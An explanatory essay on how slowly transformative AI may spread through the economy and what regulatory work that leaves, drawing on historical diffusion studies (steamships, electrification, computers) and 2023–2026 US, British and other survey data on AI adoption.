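# Safety and governance work while transformative AI spreads slowly through the economy

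## What does slow diffusion mean, and why would it leave safety work to do?

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to the rest of an economy. Economists and historians have studied it for hybrid corn, railways, cars and computers, and are now studying it for artificial intelligence (AI). How AI spreads matters to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and to AI governance, the laws, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use those systems. Much work in both fields concerns the point at which a developer trains or releases a powerful new model. If hospitals, banks and government agencies then take years or decades to adopt such models, a good deal of safety work will come after release, where people use them.

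### From invention to diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four things that people often group together as "AI progress". Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a product that people and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use the product. Diffusion is the broader social process through which adoption rises, and for a disruptive technology it may require changes to firms, social norms and laws. A review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, gives an example from legal practice: a new version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool en masse.

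In *Time for a Change*, Grübler (1996) traces most of this vocabulary to the economist Joseph Schumpeter in the 1930s and applies it to nuclear power. Enrico Fermi's Chicago reactor demonstrated controlled fission in 1942, and the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania began generating commercial electricity in 1958. About forty years later, more than a hundred reactors supplied about a fifth of American electricity. Software can face such delays too, even when a company releases it to everyone on the same day. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, adoption means use, and people need time to change their habits and workflows around a product they already have.

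Both men consider AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy comes to use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Electricity and computing are other examples. Such technologies don't arrive on a single date, because each sector has to work out its own applications.

"Transformative AI" is a stronger term, and its meaning is hard to pin down. Karnofsky (2016) gave two definitions in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The first is based on effect and covers AI that precipitates a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The second is based on capability and includes any AI that could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. His colleague Muehlhauser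 (2019) found in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* that most readers pictured far too small a change. On six measures of human wellbeing and power, the change that followed the industrial revolution was larger than that of the Black Death or the two world wars. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared the available definitions in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* and thought it still far from obvious what a change on that scale would consist of.

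When diffusion is slow, an AI system can meet one of Karnofsky's two definitions of transformative AI without meeting the other. A system that nobody uses has no effect on the economy, so it can't count as transformative under the effect definition, however capable it is. Studying the period between such a system's arrival and its general use therefore requires the capability definition, which covers AI that could change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, even if nobody has used it that way yet.

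The most capable systems of late 2026 can do some work that specialists had tried and failed to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the ordinary office work of the research group Epoch AI, none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

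### The argument in steps

The argument that slow diffusion would leave safety work to do has four steps, and each depends on a premise that a critic could reject.

1. Capability arrives before use. This needs the premise that something besides the limits of the systems holds adoption back.
2. Each new use creates risks particular to its setting. This needs the premise that harm depends on where and how people use a system, so that tests of the model alone cannot reveal all of it.
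3. Regulators, researchers and courts can complete the rules, evidence and case law for a setting only when the use exists. This needs the premise that they cannot foresee enough in advance.
4. Safety work therefore continues for as long as new uses keep appearing. This needs the premise that lessons from one setting carry over only partly to the next.

The lag between present-day AI's capability and its use is real but uneven. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants reached most software developers within one to four years of release, whereas diagnostic systems that match human accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. Some of the apparent lag may exist only because benchmarks overstate capability. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*,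 observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores, and they attribute this partly to benchmarks favouring tasks that are easy to grade. To that extent, better models would close the gap without any change in hospitals or banks.

The most disputed point in the argument is whether far more capable AI would still be adopted slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out both positions: approval, liability and reorganisation may delay adoption at any level of capability, or very capable systems may adapt themselves to each organisation and remove the obstacles to their own adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI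 doing half of them, and gives even odds that it will be less than ten years.

The claim that harm depends on the setting is easier to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite example is a tool from the health-records company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs turned out to be whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that treatment had begun. This is an imperfect example, because the flaw was in the model from the start and a better audit could have caught it before any hospital used the tool. Their phishing example, in which a fraudster writes emails to trick employees out of their passwords, is better. The model receives the same request for a persuasive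 email whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, so the harm depends entirely on what the sender does with the text.

Other risks appear only when many people have adopted the same systems, and they grow as adoption spreads. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes two. In monoculture, one or a few models become so dominant that a subtle flaw in them causes problems everywhere they are used. In cascading failure, AI agents in connected systems such as financial markets trigger one another's errors. Examining one model, or even one hospital, cannot reveal these risks.

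Rules have to wait until a technology is in use, mostly because people are bad at predicting how it will affect society. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, note that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI up to 2026 were strikingly accurate about the technology but mostly inaccurate about its social effects. Most observers did not foresee AI companions or the harm that flattering chatbots do to some users, and the AI manipulation of elections that many thought imminent did not happen. One forecaster's record is thin evidence, but regulation has often come after use. For example, American regulators added new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers that halt a market automatically, after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

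The word "complete" matters here because legislators can begin early, as the European Union did when its AI Act placed strict requirements on whole categories of high-risk use. Some measures, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring accident reports, need little knowledge of the particular use. But early rules can also go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a law labeling all of insurance high-risk treats an automated decision about a person the same as software that reads scanned forms.

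Once a use of AI exists, it becomes possible to finish the rules for it, but there is no guarantee that anyone will. Social media companies have run recommendation algorithms for years, and regulators have been slow to act, partly because it is hard to trace a given harm to a given feed. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), an article about AI in robots and other physical machines, uses the term "governance lag" for the widening gap between the speed of deployment and the much slower pace at which public institutions can observe and respond to it.

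The last step would fail if one good set of general rules could cover every later use. Some law does carry over to new uses, and the more that does, the sooner the remaining work tapers off. But two things suggest that a good part of the law will not carry over. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, so developers and deployers have to learn what works sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm. New uses also keep arriving after a technology has replaced the old one. Grübler recounts that cars had largely displaced horses in the United States by the 1930s, and only then opened up the markets in long-distance travel and commuting that created the suburbs.

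The conclusion is only that work would remain, which leaves open whether that work matters more than efforts to make the most advanced models safe in the first place. Muehlhauser suggests that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, long before most people felt it. AI could likewise settle something important before most of the economy has adopted it.

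### How much would be left after ten years?

Diffusion usually follows an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a slow finish. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid seed across American farming districts and reduced the differences between districts to three numbers: when the spread began, how steeply it rose and where it levelled off. The simplest version, the logistic curve, levels off at 100%:

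F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by year t, m is the midpoint at which half have done so, and k is the steepness. Adoption reaches 10% when e^(−k(t − m)) equals 9, at t = m − ln(9)/k, and 90% at t = m + ln(9)/k. The time between them is 2 ln(9)/k, or about 4.39/k. Grübler measures duration this way, but Levinson (2026) stresses in *The ‘b’s’ Knees* that the window is only a convention. A window from 15% to 85% would give 3.47/k for the same curve, so two studies can report different durations for the same pattern of adoption.

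To apply the curve to rule-making, let the adopters be settings, meaning a kind of use in a kind of place, such as triage in emergency wards or credit decisions in banks. Let year 0 be the year in which AI able to do the work arrives. If settings take 20 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, with a midpoint at year 15, then k is about 0.22. At year 10 the curve gives 1/(1 + e^1.10), which is about 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, so three quarters of settings have yet to adopt AI. A 20-year rise is ordinary, since durations of 15 to 30 years were the most common in Grübler's samples of American technological and social changes. If the same rise takes 4 years, with a midpoint at year 3, then k is about 1.10, and adoption has passed 99.9% by year 10.

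| | 20-year spread, midpoint at year 15 | 4-year spread, midpoint at year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption at year 0 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Adoption reaches 10% | year 5 | year 1 |
| Adoption reaches 90% | year 25 | year 5 |
| First adoptions in the busiest year | about 5.5% of settings | about 27% of settings |
| First adoptions after year 10 | 75% | about 0.05% |
| Share of the first 30 years' use that comes after year 10 | 92% | 74% |

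The bottom row assumes that each setting uses AI at a constant rate once it has adopted it. Most use comes late in both cases because a setting that adopts AI in year 3 is still using it in year 29. Cumulative use is therefore a poor guide to how much rule-making remains. It would look much the same in an economy where all the new problems had appeared by year 6 as in one where they had barely begun to appear. First adoptions are a better measure, since new problems appear when a setting first adopts AI. They are still a rough measure because regulators may take years after that to finish with a setting, so the fast case could well leave a backlog at year 10.

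The table also shows that the same number of settings need rules at either speed. With a four-year spread, more than a quarter of them start to need rules in a single year, and institutions either keep up or make the rules after the harm is done.

### Four kinds of work

That work falls into four kinds. In sector regulation, agencies that already supervise a field, as the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices in the United States, decide what evidence to require about an AI system before and after it enters that field. Deployment oversight covers monitoring, auditing, incident reporting and correction for systems already in use. Liability law determines who pays when a system causes harm, whether the developer that built it or the deployer, such as a hospital or bank, that uses it. Institutional adaptation, which is slower, gives legislatures, courts and agencies the staff,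 expertise and procedures to do the other three.

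## How long did earlier general-purpose technologies take to spread?

A 20-year rise would give regulators far more time than a 4-year one, and earlier technologies are the obvious basis for guessing which is likelier. The most commonly quoted figure, 45 years, comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which estimated how long 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, took to reach 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived sooner than older ones. This figure measures the time from a technology's invention to its adoption in a country, not the time a rich country needs to get from first use to general use.

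### What the 45 years measure

Nobody recorded the year in which Nigeria took up steamships, so Comin and Hobijn infer such dates from what happened afterwards. Their data are yearly quantities, such as tonnes of shipping, kilowatt-hours of electricity or numbers of cars. In their model a technology is a stream of successive versions. A country that has just begun gains a lot from each further version it takes up, while a country that has used the technology for decades gains little, so growth slows with the time since adoption. This term in their equation produces the slowdown:

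(μ − 1) · ln(t − T)

Here t is the current year, T is the year in which the country began to adopt the technology, and μ is a constant that Comin and Hobijn set at 1.3. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention. The slope of the term is 0.3/(t − T), which falls from 0.06 five years after adoption begins to 0.006 after fifty. Once Comin and Hobijn have allowed for national income and for a trend that they assume all countries share, a curve that is still bending sharply suggests that adoption began recently.

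In an earlier draft of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) used merchant ships with engines as an example. They put the start of adoption at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The lags from the first American steamboat patent, in 1788, are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. Their average is 97 years, nearly four times the American lag.

The 45-year average is too long as an estimate of how soon a rich country starts to use a new technology. It includes many poor countries, and the United States and Britain adopted new technologies much faster than the rest. Some very long lags also pull it up. In the draft, the mean was 47 years but the median was 35. The average also leaves out the time from first use to general use, because each lag ends when a country starts to use the technology. The dataset dates electricity from 1882, when the first commercial power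 station opened on Pearl Street in New York. Some Americans had electricity that year, but American factories did not get most of their power from it until about 1919.

The estimates are also rough. Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 pairs of a country and a technology, but for almost a third of them the method put adoption more than ten years before the invention. War, decolonisation and records that began too late explain many of these failures. Comin and Hobijn dropped these pairs, along with a few imprecise ones, so their average covers only the 836 pairs that the model fit.

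In Comin and Hobijn's draft, the average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later. Part of this acceleration may come from the sample. The data end in 2003, and the sample includes only country-technology pairs with more than ten yearly observations, so the internet, which Comin and Hobijn date from 1983, could hardly show a lag much above ten years. Countries that had yet to adopt it could not raise the average lag. But the trend was almost as steep among technologies invented before 1950, where this problem is much smaller, so most of the acceleration is probably real.

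### Later estimates, and how much countries used what they adopted

Two later studies extended the method. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covered 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, added mobile networks and clean energy, for 31 technologies in all, and found an average lag of 41 years. Both averages are close to the earlier estimate of 45 years, but this is weak confirmation because all three studies use much the same method and largely the same historical data. The differences between technologies are more informative than the agreement between these averages.

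| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag, Comin and Mestieri | Average lag, Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 119 years |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 years | 75 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | – | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 14 years |
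| Electric cars | 1973 | – | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | – | 2 years |

Solar power and electric cars break the pattern of ever-shorter lags. Fink and colleagues suggest that infrastructure, scalability and policy support may explain the differences among green technologies. The lags also depend on the starting year chosen. For example, they date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype.

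Both studies also estimate intensity of use, meaning how much a country uses a technology once it has adopted it. Comin and Mestieri found that adoption lags converged between Western and non-Western countries, while intensity of use diverged. For each later year of invention, lags were about 0.8% shorter in Western countries and 1.1% shorter elsewhere. Non-Western countries used technologies about 47% as intensively as Western ones on average, and the gap was wider for newer inventions.

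Fink and colleagues found the same divergence for inventions before 1990 and a reversal for later ones, with developing economies catching up in intensity of use. The reversal rests on three generations of mobile network, for which the data count the people living within range of a signal. Coverage is a poor measure of how much people use a network, so the reversal is weak evidence that digital technology helped developing economies catch up.

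The distinction between adopting a technology and how much it is used also limits the S-shaped, or logistic, curve, which counts adopters. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies don't follow this curve when the measure includes the amount of use. They also found that countries differ about five times as much in technology adoption as in income. A logistic curve is therefore reasonable for first adoptions, such as the number of hospitals that have started using a tool, but unreliable for how much those hospitals use it.

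### The electric motor

The electrification of American factories is the best-known example of how a technology moves from first use to general use. The economic historian Paul David made it famous by comparing the dynamo with the computer, at a time when computers were widespread but did not seem to have raised measured productivity.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories distributed power before electric motors. One water wheel or steam engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from the shafts down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and other belts passed through holes in the ceiling to the floors above. The whole network turned all day, however few machines were working, and a broken shaft stopped every machine in the room. Friction alone could consume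 between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. Initially they replaced the steam engine with a motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The owners could get power from a dam some distance away, but the work on the factory floor went on as before.

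In the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops. A manager could shut down one shop without stopping the others, and arrange the shops in almost any direction. The change typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product.

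The large gains came when each machine got its own motor, an arrangement engineers called unit drive. During the 1890s most engineers advised against it for all but the largest machines, because separate motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of a single shared motor. But unit drive removed the shafts that had carried power to the machines, so a firm could place its machines in the order the work moved and run cranes overhead. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that factories could spread out on a single storey, with lighter walls, and that a firm could change one department without stopping the rest.

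Some manufacturers understood this early. By 1901 F. B. Crocker, a Columbia University professor, was reporting gains in output of 20 to 30% or more from the same floor space, machines and workers. Yet electric motors supplied less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899. Devine puts the share at 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929, and David and Wright put it at just over half in 1919. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year on the same measure, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. The surge came roughly 40 years after Pearl Street and 20 years after Crocker's report.

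David and Wright mainly attribute the delay to the fact that the old factories still worked and it did not pay to scrap them. Ignorance of the better design explains only part of it. Electricity from utilities also became much cheaper in real terms only around 1914 to 1917, partly because political changes let utilities build regional networks. An investment boom in the 1920s then brought new factories, which firms could design around the electric motor from the start.

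Mass immigration from Europe also ended in those years, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. That gave firms a strong reason to reorganise work, whatever powered their machines. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of these labour-market changes and electrification, not to electricity alone. The British case still suggests that electric motors mattered. Britain's economy did much worse in the 1920s than that of the United States, but the capital needed per unit of output fell in every group of its manufacturing industries as they electrified between 1924 and 1937.

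Britain also electrified faster once it started. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Latecomers could copy a working system without repeating the pioneers' mistakes. If AI spreads the same way, the first hospitals or banks to reorganise around it may take much longer than the ones that copy them.

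### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation of this kind costs money before it pays off, and most of the cost is not recorded as investment in the statistics. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first dips below its true level and later rises above it.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units of output a year. It moves ten of them to planning a new layout, and output falls to 90. Statisticians see 90 units from 100 workers, so measured productivity drops from 1.00 to 0.90. But those ten workers were producing a better way to run the firm. If the statisticians counted that as output, valued at its cost, total output would still be 100 and measured productivity would not have changed.

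When the layout is ready, the ten return to production and the firm makes 120 units. Measured productivity jumps to 1.20, which is too high because it doesn't count the new layout as an input. If a year's use of the layout is worth 5 units of input, true productivity is 120/105, or about 1.14. The technology has made the firm more productive, but by less than measured, and the earlier fall in measured productivity was an illusion.

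The J-curve is a good account of how statistics can hide reorganisation, but the electrification of American manufacturing is weaker evidence for it than output per unit of capital alone suggests. In the figures that Devine reproduces, that measure fell from an index of 100 in 1879 to 49 in 1919, then rose to 75 in 1929 and 114 in 1948. This resembles a J-curve, but the index had already dropped to 70 by 1899, when electric motors still drove less than 5% of capacity, so electrification cannot have caused most of the fall. Output per hour of labour never fell in those figures, growing slowly and then quickly.

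Productivity figures can stay flat while firms reorganize around a new technology. A regulator who waited for those figures to change before acting on AI could therefore act only after firms had reorganized, when changing how they operate would cost much more.

### Electricity, computers and the internet in one country

Keeping to the United States removes the problem of averaging over rich and poor countries, though the available shares measure different things.

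| | Electric power in factories | Personal computer | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1882, first commercial power station | 1973, first computer built on a microprocessor | 1983, introduction of the TCP/IP protocol |
| Early share | Under 5% of drive capacity in 1899 | – | 18% of households in 1997 |
| Later share | Just over 50% in 1919 | 51% of households in 2000 | 42% of households in 2000 |
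| Years from start to later share | 37 | 27 | 17 |

The table shows each technology spreading faster than the last, but its measures favor the newer ones. The household shares, which come from US Census Bureau surveys, count a household with one computer in the spare room the same as one that runs a business on it, while the factory figures weight each motor by its power.

The difference is smaller on a measure closer to the factory one, which reflects how much businesses depended on computers rather than how quickly people bought them. David and Wright cite estimates of computers' share of the services that American businesses got from all their equipment, which rose from 0.56% in 1979 to 4.9% in 1985, 13.8% in 1990 and 18.4% in 1992. They judge that by the late 1980s the economy was about as computerised as manufacturing had been electrified at the start of the century. They also found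 that this share had grown at almost exactly the rate at which the motors used for unit drive spread between 1899 and 1914.

The internet probably spread quickly partly because, unlike electricity, it could run over telephone lines and on computers that many people already had. A technology delivered over the internet starts with even more of its equipment in place. That is a reason to expect people to start using it quickly, but it is little evidence of how fast organisations will reorganise around it.

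David and Wright warned against turning such resemblances into forecasts. Two curves can match by coincidence, and a technology's path depends on business decisions and public policies that nobody has made yet.

### A small sample of successes

The historical studies include thousands of observations but cover few technologies. In the 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn attributed 54% of the variation in lags to differences between technologies and only 18% to differences between countries. Anyone predicting the lag of a new technology therefore has 15 to 31 cases to work from, with average lags ranging from 2 years to more than a century.

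Those cases are also all technologies that succeeded. Comin and Mestieri started from a database of 104 technologies and kept the 25 with good data on both rich and poor countries and on the early years of use. A technology that never spread beyond a few places was unlikely to be included. This matters less if one already assumes that AI will be transformative, since successful technologies are then the right comparison, but it matters a great deal for any particular AI product, which may fail.

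The most serious limit of this evidence is that every technology on these lists needed physical equipment or people who learned to use it, and usually both. Railways needed track, electricity needed power stations and factory wiring, and the internet needed users with a reason to go online. None of these technologies could plan its own installation, train its own users or redesign a factory around itself, so their history cannot settle how fast an AI system that could do those things would spread.

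## How far did language models spread between 2023 and 2026?

The short record of language models is more direct evidence of how AI spreads than the history of motors and steamships. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Serious surveys produced estimates of US AI adoption at the end of 2025 that included 18%, 41% and 78%, which differ because the surveys measured different things. Still, they fairly consistently show that within about three years a large minority of firms and workers had taken up AI, and that most of these adopters used it lightly.

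### Counting businesses

The main official series comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau draws a sample of 1.2 million businesses and sends the survey to 200,000 every two weeks, so each business gets it about once every twelve weeks. Only about one in ten replied in late 2025, based on response counts in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026).

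Since September 2023 the Census Bureau has asked businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks, and it has changed the question twice. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces all three versions. The figures below for the first version come from *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Those for the other two come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running copy of the Census data kept by the consultancy Kent Applied.

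| Period | What counted as use | First reading | Last reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to autumn 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% | about 10% |
| November 2025 to 4 October 2026 | AI in any business function | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| From 5 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence", formerly called AI, in any business function | 24.2% | 25.0% (to 1 November) |

The first two rows are not directly comparable because the survey question changed between them. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, the original question asked about using AI to produce goods or services, not for simple tasks like drafting emails. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, gives the example of a business that uses AI only to automate its customer service, which could truthfully answer no until November 2025 and yes afterwards.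 The change made the most difference where firms used AI for office work rather than in their products. Among five large industries that Allen compared, reported use rose by 159% in manufacturing when the wording changed, against 47% in professional services. Most of the jump from 10% to 17% therefore comes from the new question, so quoting a rise from 3.7% to 25% overstates the real growth.

The second change followed an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. The Bureau also replaced the question's examples, such as machine learning and voice recognition, with new ones, such as generative tools for marketing, product design and coding. The new name could put some respondents off, and the new examples could remind others of tools they use. So far neither effect is visible in the national figure, which moved from 24.6% to 24.2% and then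 to 25.0%. Health care fell by three points at the change, but its last reading under the old name was unusually high, and two readings under the new name are too few to tell whether the wording affected the answers.

Larger firms use AI more. Averaging the six surveys up to 4 October 2026, Willison found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 33.5% of those with 100 to 249 and between 21% and 24% in every size group below 50. Firms with one to four employees were slightly more likely to use it than those with five to nine.

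Short-term changes in these data can be misleading. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the same series and wrote in its title that adoption was trending down at large companies. Their rate had fallen from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Under the second wording, the rate for those companies rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

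The Bureau added a longer set of questions to its survey between November 2025 and February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which analyses the answers, puts adoption at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it was 50 to 60%. But 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52% of users, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and IT at 41%.

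### Workers, payments and other countries

Surveys of workers give higher figures. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed 5,000 to 6,000 Americans every quarter since August 2024 about generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Allen reports that 41% of workers said in November 2025 that they used it for their job, up from 31% a year earlier. Workers can answer yes however little they use it, and whether or not their employer knows.

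Other pollsters get similar results with different thresholds for who counts as an AI user. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026 and found that half used AI at work, up from 21% in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 adults in summer 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* (2026) and found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least once a month.

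Firms and workers agree on which sectors lead, though the levels are far apart. Allen gives both for the end of 2025:

| Sector | Firms using AI (Census Bureau) | Workers using generative AI (Bick, Blandin and Deming) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate and rental | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | 21% |

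Payment records don't depend on what survey respondents think "use" means. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, checks which of its business customers pay an AI company. By September 2026 more than half did, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). This method misses free tools and AI features inside other software, so it should undercount use, yet it gives about twice the Census rate. That is probably because Ramp's customers are not typical of American businesses, although the Census figure may also be too low. Ramp's data are better for measuring trends than levels, and they show steady growth at businesses of every size since early 2023.

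They also show that OpenAI's share of customers levelled off after 2025 and that Anthropic overtook it in 2026. Fewer than 6% of the businesses in Ramp's data use platforms associated with open-source models, though such models have recently gained ground quickly among heavy users (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). These market shares matter as much as total adoption for the risk of monoculture.

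In Britain, growth has been faster on the government's own measure. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), published in October, is based on 3,503 telephone interviews with businesses between January and April. Adoption rose from 16% to 32% in a year and stood at 45% in real estate, Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. In a separate business survey by the ONS, the country's statistical office, the share of firms using at least one AI technology almost tripled between late 2023 and June 2026, The Next Web reported.

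Workers in the European Union use generative AI less than those in America or Britain. According to a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis comparison cited by the ONS, 43% of American workers used it for their jobs in early 2026, compared with about 36% in Britain and smaller shares in France, Germany and Italy.

### Why 18%, 41% and 78% can describe the same economy

The highest of the three American estimates, 78%, is the share of the labour force that works at a firm using AI. It comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of 1,032 business executives in November 2025. The Census figure of 18% is the share of firms that use AI, and the 41% is the share of workers who use generative AI themselves.

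A hypothetical economy of 100 firms shows how far apart these measures can be. It has roughly the American mix of firm sizes, with 95 small firms, four medium ones and one large one. Allen reports that US firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but have 27% of employment, while the 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees have 56%. Suppose that the large firm, all the medium ones and 13 of the small ones use AI. Half the workers at those firms use it themselves, and so do 60 workers at small firms that have not adopted it.

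| | Small | Medium | Large | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 95 | 4 | 1 | 100 |
| Workers per firm | 6 | 90 | 1,170 | – |
| All workers | 570 | 360 | 1,170 | 2,100 |
| Firms using AI | 13 | 4 | 1 | 18 |
| Workers at those firms | 78 | 360 | 1,170 | 1,608 |
| Workers who use AI themselves | 99 | 180 | 585 | 864 |

Everyone in this economy has answered correctly, yet adoption is 18% when counted by firm, 41% (864 out of 2,100) when counted by worker, and 77% (1,608 out of 2,100) when weighted by employment.

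In the example every medium and large firm uses AI, but in the real economy only about 30% of large firms told the Census Bureau in early 2026 that they did. Weighting the Census answers by employment therefore raises the estimate from 18% to only 32%. Before the Bureau published the weighted figure, Allen wrote that differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis were probably the main reason the surveys disagreed. The weighted figure suggests these differences explain less of the disagreement than Allen thought. Weighting accounts for 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%, which leaves 46 points between two estimates that both concern AI in general and both give large firms more weight.

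The form of the question probably explains part of the remaining difference. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and data processing with machine learning, and counted any firm that used at least one. Such a list reminds people of things they would not have called AI. Counting only text generation with language models lowers the estimate from 78% to 54%. The Census Bureau also asks only about the last two weeks, and Allen suggests that businesses may still take its question to mean substantial use. Around 10% of Census respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI, while the senior executives the Atlanta Fed surveyed may know more or may feel pressure to say yes. No published data separate these effects.

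Allen's advice on which figure to use still holds despite this problem. The Census series is the best estimate of how many businesses have adopted AI, the worker survey is the best estimate of how many people use it in their jobs, and the Atlanta figure is an upper bound on how many people have access to it at work.

### How much do adopters use it?

The Atlanta survey was part of a larger project described in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Researchers put the same questions to executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, for an average of 1.5 hours, or about 4% of a 40-hour week.

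Surveys of workers also find that heavy use is uncommon, although some people, such as programmers, may well use AI all day. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". It found use in many occupations and tasks, but within most of them fewer than half the workers had adopted AI. People who do nearly the same job often differ in whether they use AI at all, so what the technology can do for a job cannot fully explain who uses it.

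The benefits are also concentrated. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 9% of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all hours saved. Workers estimated these savings themselves and nobody checked them against output, but the skew is too large to be due entirely to ordinary misjudgement.

British firms also report shallow use of AI. The ONS found that the average number of AI technologies per business barely changed between September 2023 and June 2026, although many more businesses took up at least one. Only 15% of businesses with ten or more employees said that over half their staff used AI in their daily work.

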